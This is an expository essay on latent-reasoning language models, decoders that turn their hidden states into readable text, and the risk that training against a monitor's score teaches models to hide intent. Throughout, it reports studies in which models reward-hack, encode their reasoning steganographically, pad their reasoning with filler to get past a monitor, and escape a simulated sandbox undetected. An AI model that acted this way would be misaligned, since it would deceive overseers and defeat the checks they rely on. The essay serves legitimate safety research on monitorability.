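# Training pressure on decoded latent reasoning and the risk of hidden intent

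## Latent reasoning, its decoders and training pressure

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps help the model because each token it writes becomes input for later tokens. They also help supervisors, because a person or a second model can read them. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading the chain of thought for misbehaviour can work far better than watching actions and final outputs alone.

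In latent reasoning, a model carries out its intermediate steps in vectors (long lists of numbers) that it feeds back to itself, instead of writing them out. People can't read these vectors directly, but a decoder can turn them into text. If the decoded text shows the model planning to cheat, the developer could keep training until the text no longer shows such a plan, which may or may not be a good idea. The training might remove the plan, or it might remove only the signs of it in the text, and someone who has only the text cannot tell which has happened.

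### From written steps to vectors

To produce a token, a model turns its input tokens into vectors and runs them through a stack of layers. The vector that comes out at the last position is called the final hidden state. The model projects it onto the vocabulary to get a probability for every possible next token, then samples one and feeds it back in as the next input.

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils Ana has left after she buys 4 boxes of 12 and gives away 9. If it reasons in writing, it produces "4 × 12 = 48", then "48 − 9 = 39", then the answer, 39. Once it has written 48, every later step can use that number, and a reader can check it.

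Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut that skips the projection and the sampling. The final hidden state itself goes back in as the next input. With x for the problem and z_k for the latent state at step k, the sequence is

x, z_1, z_2, …, z_K, answer, where z_k = f(x, z_1, …, z_(k−1))

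and f is the model. With K = 2, the pencil problem becomes x, z_1, z_2, 39. It is tempting to suppose that z_1 stands for the 48 and z_2 for the 39, but nothing forces that division of labour. Hao and colleagues report that a single state can encode several alternative next steps at once, so that the model searches breadth-first where a written chain would commit to one path. So z_1 might hold the 48 together with a second route to the answer (three full boxes, plus the 3 pencils left in the fourth).

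*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes Coconut's training as starting from written steps and gradually replacing them with latent ones. In the pencil example, the model would train first on both written lines, then with z_1 in place of the multiplication, then with no written lines. Another design, CODI, stays closer to language. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that CODI trains a student model to give the right answer and to match its hidden states, at particular steps, to those of a teacher that writes out its reasoning. CODI's states are presumably easier to put back into words, though the training objective does not guarantee it. The systems in that study are small, and the largest is a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

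One reason to give up readable reasoning is that projection and sampling throw away almost all the information in the model's last layer, as the essay *Reflections on Neuralese* points out. "Neuralese" is a popular nickname for these vectors. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one token carries at most about 16 bits, while a hidden state of 768 numbers at 16 bits each could in principle carry 12,288. The essay warns that ratios of this kind don't hold in practice. It reports that with Coconut, GPT-2 small needed between a third and a tenth as many reasoning tokens for roughly the same performance.

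### Reading a latent state

The logit lens is the easiest way to read a state because it needs no extra training. A researcher applies the model's own output projection to z_1 and looks at which tokens score highest. If "48" scores near the top for the pencil problem, that is evidence about what the state contains. But latent reasoning is useful because it preserves information that this projection discards, so the tokens can give only a compressed version of the state, as *Reflections on Neuralese* observes of projection in general.

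A trained text decoder is a separate model that takes the state as input and writes a description of it, called the readout. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests a similar approach as one way to keep future systems monitorable: train another model to translate their reasoning into text that a monitor can use. There are no known correct translations of vectors into English to train the decoder on, so it needs another signal of translation quality. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), for example, one model describes the activation in text and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

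An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a vector from inside the model and returns a score rather than text, such as 0.93 for "this model is copying the answer". The score is itself the judgment, and there is no readout for anyone to inspect. Probes are already used at large scale on models that still write their reasoning. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system in which probes form the first layer. Reviewer models then examine reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript.

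### Where training can reach the reasoner

A system with a text decoder has three parts. The reasoner, with weights θ, goes from the problem through the latent states to the answer. The decoder, with weights φ, turns each state into a readout. The monitor reads the readouts and returns a score s, higher when something looks wrong. If a developer put everything into one training objective, the quantity to minimise would look like this:

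L = L_task(θ) + α · L_explain(θ, φ) + β · s(θ, φ)

L_task measures how badly the reasoner performs its task. L_explain is the decoder's explanation loss, which in an NLA is the distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. α and β weight the two terms other than L_task, and training can change the reasoner through either of those terms.

When the developer trains the decoder and reasoner together, the gradient of the explanation loss flows back through z_k into θ and changes the reasoner's weights to make its states easier to describe. The resulting descriptions are not necessarily more complete. If the developer freezes the reasoner and trains only φ, this gradient does not reach θ.

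How the monitor's score enters training depends on the kind of monitor. A probe's score is a smooth function of the activation, so gradients can pass directly through it. A monitor that reads text depends on a sampling step that blocks the ordinary gradient, so the developer would typically use reinforcement learning instead. This subtracts a penalty from the reward when s is high, which makes the penalised states less likely. Both methods are training pressure, because a judgement about how the reasoning looks changes the reasoning. The term also covers less obvious cases, such as a developer who sets β to zero, runs the training ten times and uses the monitor to pick the model with the cleanest readouts to ship.

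Developers can put training pressure on a model's reasoning by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the written chains of thought of some models during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that the effect on monitorability was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly accepted this conclusion, judging that the evidence answered about 80 per cent of the worry that the incident would otherwise have raised. The case concerns written reasoning, but a score on decoded readouts could accidentally become part of a reward in the same way.

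### What the pressure can do

Suppose the file with the pencil problem also contains the answer key, which the model is not supposed to use. A researcher can check whether the model uses the key by putting a wrong number in it, say 41, and seeing whether the model's answer becomes 41. The invented figures below show the three possible results of training against the monitor's score, with counts for 100 such problems before and after training.

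| | Model copies the key | Readout mentions the key | Correct answers with the key removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pressure | 40 | 36 | 70 |
| The behaviour goes away | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| The behaviour stays, the readout no longer shows it | 40 | 2 | 70 |
| The model loses capability | 2 | 2 | 45 |

A monitor that reads readouts has access only to the middle column, which is the same in the last three rows. The developer wanted the outcome in the second row. The third row is obfuscation, in which the unwanted behaviour persists but the evidence the monitor relied on disappears. This has already happened in experiments that penalised written reasoning. In the last row, the training stopped the copying but also damaged the model's arithmetic. Real results can be mixtures of these outcomes.

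A suspicious reader might notice crude obfuscation, such as readouts that turn vague or empty. Steganographic encoding is harder to catch because the readout looks like ordinary working ("4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 9 = 39") while the state also carries other information that the model uses, here the number from the key.

The top row also has a gap. The model copied 40 times and the key appeared in the readout 36 times, so the decoder missed four cases before anyone had trained against it. *Reflections on Neuralese* gives an example of how this ordinary decoder error arises. One way to train a decoder is to have it predict, from a vector, the context that produced the vector. Suppose the request "Please write me secure code" produces two different states, one amounting to a plan to write the code faithfully and the other to a plan to deceive the user while writing it. A decoder that works exactly as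 designed gives the same readout for both, because both arose from the same request. The readout omits the intent even though no one has hidden it. A state may also hold a concept that has no compact wording, since token embeddings fill very little of the vector space.

A clean readout alongside bad behaviour doesn't establish obfuscation. Readouts that showed the behaviour before the training pressure but not after would suggest it, provided the behaviour itself hadn't changed. Even that needs a comparison, because any further training can move the reasoner's states away from those the decoder was trained on. The natural control is a second copy of the reasoner given the same amount of training without a monitor in the objective.

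### Monitorability in 2026

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a given behaviour from the evidence available to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example that a model whose chain of thought includes its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one whose chain of thought omits it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts actions, outputs and anything else available as evidence, which would include decoded readouts.

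Written reasoning has been useful to monitors partly because, when a task is hard enough, the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation and the model has to expose its reasoning to get the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the earlier work behind this claim. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring a fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. Adopting latent reasoning is one such decision, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites Korbak and colleagues, among others, for the warning that it could lead to the loss of readable reasoning.

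Two publications from late 2026 suggest that the opportunity to monitor reasoning is shrinking even in models that still write it out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) tracks two proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability is what a model can solve without writing out steps, and CoT controllability is how far it can shape its written reasoning on request. OpenAI found that no-CoT reasoning improves with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity in the base model (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can raise controllability. The perplexity result is concerning because lowering perplexity is roughly the purpose of pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gives evidence for the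 same link and asks all frontier laboratories to publish how their models compare on the two measures.

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale, but it calls both proxies imperfect. That caution seems right, particularly for controllability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) treats whether higher controllability lowers monitorability as an open empirical question. The Russian business outlet Инк, summarizing the OpenAI study, notes that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor.

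The UK institute's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), followed in December. It found that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including ones that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only by explicitly instructing the models to do it.

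A further experiment had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of all runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16 per cent of the total. The tested version was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off.

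None of these findings comes from decoding a latent state, and none shows what happens when someone trains a model against a readout. Both of OpenAI's proxies concern only written reasoning. So do the institute's results on unwritten mathematics and omitted content, which measure what the written reasoning leaves out. The sandbox figure concerns actions.

Astra is also not known to be a latent reasoner in the sense of x, z_1, …, z_K. Reports describe it as a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it emits a token. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats that as a rumour and asks whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning at all. Still, a model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing out any reasoning has done the work in its activations, whatever its architecture, so monitoring that work requires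 examining the activations. draganover reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

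## Why pressure on the readout may teach hiding

The case for expecting hiding starts with an experiment on written reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models often write that they are about to hack, and a chain-of-thought monitor looks for phrases like "Let's hack", an example given by Korbak and colleagues.

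Baker and colleagues used a monitor during reinforcement learning to score how suspicious each written chain of thought looked, and subtracted that score from the reward. This led to obfuscation. According to Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, the visible evidence of hacking fell faster than the hacking did.

An example with invented figures shows how the penalty can favour hiding. Suppose an honest attempt solves the task 30 per cent of the time, a hack always gets the full reward of 1, and the penalty for suspicious reasoning is 0.8. An honest attempt scores 0.3 on average. A hack that the model mentions in its reasoning scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and a hack that it doesn't mention scores 1. The penalty makes honesty score higher than open hacking, as the developer hoped, but the unmentioned hack still scores highest. Which behaviour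 the model learns depends on what it tries during training, and leaving a sentence out of its reasoning is a small change that it could easily make by chance.

The experiment dates from March 2025 and is now useful mainly as proof that the effect can occur. It left open how the model managed without the missing sentences. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) note in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that Baker and colleagues did not show that the model used the cleaned-up text for any computation, so the text may have played no part in reaching the answer.

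### Where the missing reasoning goes

Readable reasoning may disappear from a model's text because the model reasons in its activations instead, so that the particular words it writes no longer matter, or because it writes its reasoning in a code. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) set out to show that penalties can lead a model to use such a code.

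Researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to multiply numbers such as 234 and 789, and penalised the string "*" in its written working. The model switched to "times". When they added "times" and several other words to the list of penalised strings, it switched to a typesetting command for the multiplication dot. They then banned about 70 synonyms, and it used a Unicode character that looks like an asterisk and wasn't on the list.

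In another task, the model had to track which way up a coin lay after a series of flips and was penalised for writing "Heads" or "Tails". It learned to write "R" and "L" instead. To check that the model relied on these letters in its reasoning, the researchers forced the first step to a fixed letter, whatever the correct one was. Accuracy dropped from 98 per cent to about 55, close to chance. In a third task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about stories and was penalised for writing certain characters' names. It learned to use substitutes for those names and also for names that had never appeared in training. Its accuracy dipped as the names disappeared, then recovered as the substitutes replaced them.

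The model did not learn these codes easily. Skaf and colleagues phased in the coin-flip penalties after the model had begun to learn the task, and they added a separate penalty for very short answers so that it couldn't avoid the others by writing almost nothing. Even so, only one of three coin-flip runs converged within six hours. The monitor only checked for a list of forbidden strings, and a person who read "R, L, L, R" in answer to a question about coins would probably work out the code in a minute.

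Schulz and colleagues studied a harder kind of hiding, in which the text looks like ordinary work on another subject. Their models answered an everyday request while also doing a hidden task, such as keeping a running total, and recorded each intermediate result in surface features of the answer, such as the formatting of individual words. The researchers distinguish three skills. In steganographic messaging, the prompt supplies the numbers and the model only has to hide them. In encoded reasoning, the model computes in an illegible format without trying to make it look innocent. In steganographic reasoning, the model must both compute and disguise its results, using each hidden result as the input to the next.

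With reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging in about a hundred steps. On steganographic reasoning, it had reached only 69 per cent accuracy by step 760, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It got the first hidden value right but was near chance from the third onwards. Schulz and colleagues think the model worked out the first few results internally and then wrote them down, which is messaging rather than steganographic reasoning. Supervised training on worked examples succeeded for some combinations of model and task, but took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. For several others, it never succeeded within the budget.

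The one exception came when the ordinary request was a packing puzzle, in which the model tries different ways to fill a bag. There, the same 35-billion-parameter model reached 100 per cent within about twenty steps. The model is free to choose which packings to try, so its choices can encode a number without spoiling the answer. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to hide its working this way even when the reward depended only on the final hidden answer, while the smaller model stayed at chance under that reward. The researchers also corrupted single values in the hidden working of successful models. Past the first three or four positions, no model recovered the true sequence, which is decent evidence that the models were using what they had written.

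This result is reassuring for written reasoning, but only about hidden computation, which proved hard. A long concealed plan would need that skill. The model in the pencil example that copies 39 (or the planted 41) from an answer key doesn't need it, because it only has to carry one two-digit number past the monitor to the answer, and passing hidden messages was easy.

Zhou and Tao found that models evaded a penalty without using coded language. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write programs in an environment that showed it one test and withheld others. The usual hack was to write a program that returns the expected answer to the visible test. Zhou and Tao's monitor cut the model's written reasoning off early and prompted it for an answer. An answer that already matched the model's final one counted as suspicious, because this hack needs no working out. They used the monitor's score as a penalty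 in six training runs.

The median score at the end was zero in all six runs, but hacks made up between 9 and 16 per cent of attempts in three of them and between 88 and 94 per cent in the other three. Each of the two monitor versions produced both low-hacking and high-hacking runs, and runs with the same version differed only in random seed. Reading the reasoning showed that one way models beat the measurement was to open with generic planning and filler, which pushed the hack past the monitor's cutoff. The low-hacking runs may just have been slower to reach high rates of hacking, since Zhou and Tao stopped every run at step 120 and do not claim that those models were under control.

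A model's reasoning can also become uninformative when nobody has penalised it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) rewarded three open models for the wrong behaviour, such as exceeding a word limit set in the prompt, but neither rewarded nor penalised their reasoning. The models reward-hacked in 87 per cent of test cases on average, compared with 5 per cent for copies trained on the correct reward. A monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the hacks. In the word-limit task, the models mostly reasoned about how to stay within the limit, but their answers could be three times the permitted length. Yan and Hewitt suggest that models tend to reason about how to follow the prompt while learning to produce whatever earns the reward.

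Penalising the reasoning is one of several causes of obfuscation, so a developer who applies no such penalty hasn't ruled out the others. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, often found invalid working behind correct answers, even though its set-up included no monitor. It also cites work by Haskins and colleagues in which models learned to leave misbehaviour out of their reasoning after fine-tuning on documents that merely described a monitor. Zhou and Tao cite Mitrani Hadida and colleagues for the finding that supervising only a model's outputs can obscure its reasoning, and that the effect carries over to other tasks.

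### What changes when the reasoning is latent

Written reasoning has a built-in protection against hiding, because on hard enough tasks the model needs its text to get the answer. As Korbak and colleagues explain, information in a standard transformer can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens the model writes, so removing words removes part of the model's working memory. That is presumably why the story-reading model in Skaf and colleagues' experiment got worse before it found substitutes. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models have trouble evading monitors when they need to write out their reasoning to solve the task.

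A latent reasoner with a decoder attached doesn't have this protection. The model computes z_2 from the state z_1, not from the readout of z_1, so a developer could delete every readout without changing the model's answers. The penalty therefore applies to text the model never uses, and the model can change that text without giving worse answers, provided it can find states that support the same answer but decode differently. Redwood Research, in *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, proposes a proxy for how much step-by-step work a model can do without verbalising it. In a latent reasoner, that amount can grow with every state in the chain.

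The training signal is different as well. With p_φ(t | z) for the probability that the decoder writes the readout t when given the state z, the gradient of the expected penalty for a single state is

∇_θ E[s(t)] = E[ s(t) · ∇_θ log p_φ(t | z(θ)) ]

This is the standard reinforcement-learning estimator, with the decoder's words as the random choice. Training uses it to change the reasoner so that the decoder becomes less likely to write the words the monitor flagged, and the reasoner's answer does not appear in it. In written reasoning, the same kind of penalty makes certain tokens less likely, and because the model goes on to read those tokens, the penalty changes something that affects what the model does next. In a latent reasoner, the connection to behaviour depends entirely on whether the features the decoder describes also produce the behaviour.

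Hiding reasoning may be easier for a latent reasoner because the decoder writes the innocent-looking cover text. Schulz and colleagues suspect that steganographic reasoning is hard because the model has to recover the last hidden value, compute the next, hide it and write sensible cover text, all in one pass through its layers. This hypothesis would explain the packing puzzle result, since the choices that carry the hidden number there require no other work. A latent reasoner only needs to keep its information in parts of the state that the decoder doesn't use, which resemble the puzzle's free choices more than the formatting of an essay. If the hypothesis is right, the reassuring half of the study's results may not carry over to latent reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested this, and all the models in the study wrote their hidden work in visible output with their chains of thought switched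 off.

### How much room there is

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits, because 2 to the power of 17 is 131,072. A latent state of 2,048 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes 32,768 bits, almost two thousand times as much. Like the GPT-2 figures given earlier, this is an upper bound on storage and a poor guide to usable capacity. Many of the possible bit patterns are vectors the model would never produce, and others differ so slightly that later layers would treat them alike.

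Comparing one state with one token is also slightly unfair, because a written chain of 2,000 tokens can hold at most about 34,000 bits, roughly the ceiling for a single state. Most strings of tokens look odd, so a model hiding information in normal-looking text can use only a small fraction of that capacity. A latent state only has to look normal to the decoder, because nothing else reads it.

It is more useful to compare the state's capacity with the number of bits a particular piece of misbehaviour needs. Choosing one two-digit number takes fewer than 7 bits. If only 1 per cent of the state's nominal capacity were usable, and the decoder correctly reported nine tenths of that, about 33 bits would remain unreported, enough for the answers to several pencil problems. The capacity argument therefore supports the claim that hiding is possible much better than the claim that it is likely.

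A readout is also much smaller than the state it describes. At 150 tokens it can carry at most about 2,550 bits, so over the full range of storable values a great many states must share each readout. Denamganaï (2026) describes the same overlap in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Any description is true of a whole set of activations, and a vague one such as "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. A monitor that has only the description can't tell the activations in that set apart. Some of the overlap can come from the training objective. The NLA that Denamganaï studied is trained to match the direction of the original activation but not its length, so the text doesn't have to distinguish a vector from one twice as long in the same direction.

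In tests on ordinary activations, without latent reasoning, this NLA's explanations always matched the right activation better than they matched descriptions of activations from other conversations. They were much worse at distinguishing a true description from a fluent one with a single false claim, matching the true one better only 60.2 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. With only 35 pairs and a standard error of 6.7 points, the true figure could be close to chance. Monitoring for hidden intent often requires such fine distinctions, for instance between a model that has only read the answer key and one that is also copying from it.

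### A two-number example

A toy calculation shows how a penalty on the visible part of a state can push a behaviour into the hidden part. Let a latent state consist of two numbers, z_1 and z_2 (here the two parts of one state, where earlier they were successive states). The unwanted behaviour has strength z_1 + z_2, and the decoder can only see z_1. Training minimises

(z_1 + z_2 − 1)² + L·z_1² + z_2²

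The first term represents a task that rewards the behaviour at full strength, as a flawed scoring rule would. The second is the monitor's penalty on what the decoder shows, with weight L. The last is an ordinary drawback of using the hidden route, perhaps that it takes up capacity the model could use for something else.

At the minimum both derivatives are zero, which gives

(z_1 + z_2 − 1) + L·z_1 = 0
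(z_1 + z_2 − 1) + z_2 = 0

Subtracting one from the other gives z_2 = L·z_1, so z_1 = 1/(2L + 1) and z_2 = L/(2L + 1). With L = 1, the visible part z_1 and the hidden part z_2 are both 0.333, and the behaviour has strength 0.667. When the developer raises L to 9, the visible part falls by 84 per cent, to 0.053, but the behaviour falls by only 21 per cent, to 0.526, because the hidden part grows to 0.474. As L increases further, the visible part approaches zero, but the behaviour stays above one half.

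How far the behaviour falls depends heavily on the penalty for hiding. If the last term is c·z_2² instead of z_2², the solution becomes z_1 = 1/(1 + L + L/c), with z_2 = (L/c)·z_1. Raising L from 1 to 9 then has these effects.

| Cost of the hidden route | Visible part | Behaviour | Fall in visible part | Fall in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.333 → 0.053 | 0.667 → 0.526 | 84% | 21% |
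| c = 9 | 0.474 → 0.091 | 0.526 → 0.182 | 81% | 65% |
| No hidden route | 0.500 → 0.100 | 0.500 → 0.100 | 80% | 80% |

The visible part, z_1, falls by almost the same amount in every row, so someone watching only z_1 could not tell which row applied. In the bottom row, the penalty removes most of the behaviour, as the developer wanted. It also does this if a better decoder reads the sum z_1 + z_2 and the penalty applies to that sum.

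The developer could also correct the scoring so that the task no longer rewards the behaviour. The target in the first term then changes from 1 to 0, and the best values of both numbers are zero whatever L is. In this example, the penalty on the readout leads to hiding only when something else rewards the behaviour.

The example also assumes that both numbers contribute equally to the behaviour, while in a real model the hidden route might work less well. The decoder stays fixed. The loss is smooth, with a single minimum that training is sure to reach, whereas a real model has to find the hidden route first, and Skaf and colleagues' failed coin-flip runs show that it may not. The behaviour moves from z_1 to z_2 because that lowers the loss, and nothing in the equations represents an intention to deceive.

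### Why hiding might not happen

In a real latent reasoner, some forces work against hiding, and some of them could be strong, so hiding may be less automatic than it looks in the example.

A state has to be useful to the steps that come after it. If the later layers get "copy the number from the key" from the same features that the decoder describes, the model can't scramble those features without breaking its own behaviour, unless it also learns a second representation that the later layers can use. Some evidence suggests that useful information tends to stay readable by default. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), text decoders built for the original models still named secret words at 14 to 27 per cent of positions in copies fine-tuned to conceal them. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez,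 Barmina and colleagues, 2026), a related method that decodes the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations recovered the word for most of the test models. But these models had been trained only to keep the word out of their output, and not against the decoder.

Hidden computation may also be hard to learn. The failures in Schulz and colleagues' study occurred despite instructions, worked examples and rewards for every correct hidden value, none of which a model would get in a normal training run. If a latent reasoner needed many coordinated changes before hiding helped, training might remove the behaviour instead, because that would be simpler. Latent states may present their own difficulties, even if the one Schulz and colleagues suspect doesn't apply to them.

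A decoder that covers more of the state also leaves less room for hiding. In the two-number example, the hidden route exists because the decoder ignores half of the state. A decoder that has to account for the whole state, as an NLA does when it rebuilds the activation from its own text, should have fewer blind spots, though it will still have some. The best NLA in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* explained 70 per cent of the variance in a small Qwen model's activations, so its text missed the other 30 per cent. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true statements either. Another NLA in the same study scored 68 per cent, yet almost everything it wrote was implausible, even with no pressure on the model.

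Breadth probably helps most against behaviour that changes the state a lot. A two-digit number could go unnoticed in the unexplained 30 per cent, but a plan that runs through every state in a long chain would be harder to fit there.

### How close the evidence comes

A direct test would be to take a latent reasoner with a known bad behaviour, penalise it for what a monitor finds in its decoded steps, and then measure the behaviour separately. A brief literature search found no such experiment, though a thorough search might. Without that evidence, there is no basis for estimating how often the pressure would produce hiding, or for saying that it usually would.

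Some existing work studies systems close to the one the missing experiment needs. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) studies CODI and its variant SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to reconstruct each written step from the matching latent state, and the decoder's loss forms part of the reasoner's training. In the earlier notation, α is above zero and β is zero, so no monitor penalises what the description contains. SIM-CoT is a natural place to run the missing experiment because its decoder has written steps to learn from and adding the penalty looks like a modest change to the code. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) is about detecting misaligned reasoning in Coconut-type models.

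The next closest evidence comes from experiments on the activations of ordinary models. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) stress-tested activation detectors and found that some types failed under training pressure while others kept working. *Can You Hide From a Natural Language Autoencoder?*, by yogesh, reports a small experiment on a text decoder. Ordinary concealment left the secret readable, while training aimed at what the decoder reads hid it but weakened the behaviour somewhat. These results bear on latent reasoning because the monitored object is a vector and the model doesn't depend on the monitor's output. However, these models don't feed the monitored vectors back to themselves as a chain of thought, so the experiments can't show whether a step could be hidden from the monitor and still be used by the next step.

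The studies by Baker and colleagues, Skaf and colleagues, and Zhou and Tao apply the most similar training pressure, since in all three a penalty based on the reasoning changed the model's weights. But their systems are the least similar, because the models wrote their reasoning in tokens and read it back. The incentive to hide carries over best from written to latent reasoning, because training that rewards a behaviour but penalises evidence of it favours hiding in either kind of system. Whether a latent reasoner would find it easier or harder to act on that incentive is an open question, though the differences in what the model reads back, what produces the cover text and how much of the state the decoder captures mostly suggest it would be easier.

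## Training the decoder separately from the reasoner

A decoder has to learn from some loss, and if that loss also changes the reasoner, it can shape the readouts before anyone has built a monitor. With θ and φ again for the weights of the reasoner and the decoder, a developer can choose between these arrangements:

Joint training: minimise L_task(θ) + α · L_explain(z(θ), φ) over θ and φ.

Stopped gradient: minimise L_task(θ) + α · L_explain(sg[z(θ)], φ) over θ and φ.

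Fitting afterwards: minimise L_task(θ), freeze the reasoner at the result θ*, then minimise L_explain(z(θ*), φ) over φ alone.

The operator sg ("stop gradient") passes the states to the decoder unchanged but makes training treat them as constants. The explanation loss therefore changes the reasoner only in joint training. With a stopped gradient, the decoder still trains alongside the reasoner, whereas a decoder fitted afterwards starts training after the reasoner has finished.

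### Joint training

Joint training became popular because it makes latent reasoners more accurate. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that Coconut models can collapse when given more latent states. Going from four states to five cut one model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics to 12.5 per cent. The failed models' states had become nearly identical and decoded mostly to numbers, with the plus and minus signs gone.

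SIM-CoT's decoder has the same architecture as the reasoner. It receives a single state z_k and has to write the k-th step of a reference solution. In the pencil problem, it should produce "4 × 12 = 48" from z_1 and "48 − 9 = 39" from z_2. With y_(k,t) for the t-th token of step k, the loss is

L_step = −Σ_k Σ_t log p_φ(y_(k,t) | z_k, y_(k,<t))

and the full objective is a weighted sum of L_step and the ordinary loss on the answer. If the decoder gives the token "48" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.95 it adds only 0.05. Training can close the gap by improving the decoder or by changing z_1 so that the 48 is easier to read, and joint training does both. The developer can then discard the decoder or keep it to produce readouts.

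Wei and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, on GSM8k-Aug, a set of grade-school problems whose reference steps are bare arithmetic expressions.

| Reasoner | Latent, no decoder loss | Latent, with decoder loss | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
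| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

Other designs have copied the idea. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a variant for looped models, LOTUS-aux, in which the reasoner produces all its latent blocks in parallel and an auxiliary decoder must recover one written step from each block. LOTUS-aux also uses the decoder only during training.

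CoLT, which Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CoLT*, built for questions about images, uses the decoder in two directions. The reasoner is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that thinks in three latent states, and the decoder is a much smaller Qwen model. Forward decoding resembles SIM-CoT, except that each state has to yield the next step, so z_1 would have to produce "48 − 9 = 39". Its gradient reaches the reasoner. In backward decoding, the decoder reads a written step and produces a hidden state h_k of its own, which should point in the same direction as the reasoner's latent state:

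L_bwd = (1/K) · Σ_k ‖ h_k/‖h_k‖ − sg(z_k)/‖sg(z_k)‖ ‖²

A third loss trains a small network to predict each latent state from the one before it. With all three losses, CoLT averaged 79.1 per cent on eight benchmarks, compared with 74.0 for SIM-CoT on the same base model and 75.7 for written reasoning.

Because of the stop-gradient in L_bwd, backward decoding should change only the decoder. But when Hu and colleagues tested each loss separately, backward decoding alone raised the average on four benchmarks from 63.6 to 69.3, more than forward decoding did (68.0). The backward loss could help indirectly when combined with the forward loss, by changing the decoder that the forward gradient passes through, but under the published formula it cannot by itself affect a reasoner that answers without the decoder. Either the code differs from that formula or something else in those runs caused the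 gain. Anyone who relies on a stopped gradient for safety should therefore compute the gradient of the decoder's loss with respect to the reasoner's weights and confirm that it is zero.

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, compared types of supervision on one small model, GPT-2, again with GSM8k-Aug. In trajectory supervision, Coconut's method of gradually replacing written steps with latent states trains the early states to help predict the steps that are still written. Space supervision ties each state to the content of its own step. They did this either by pulling the state towards the average embedding of the step's tokens or by jointly training a decoder, as SIM-CoT does.

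| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
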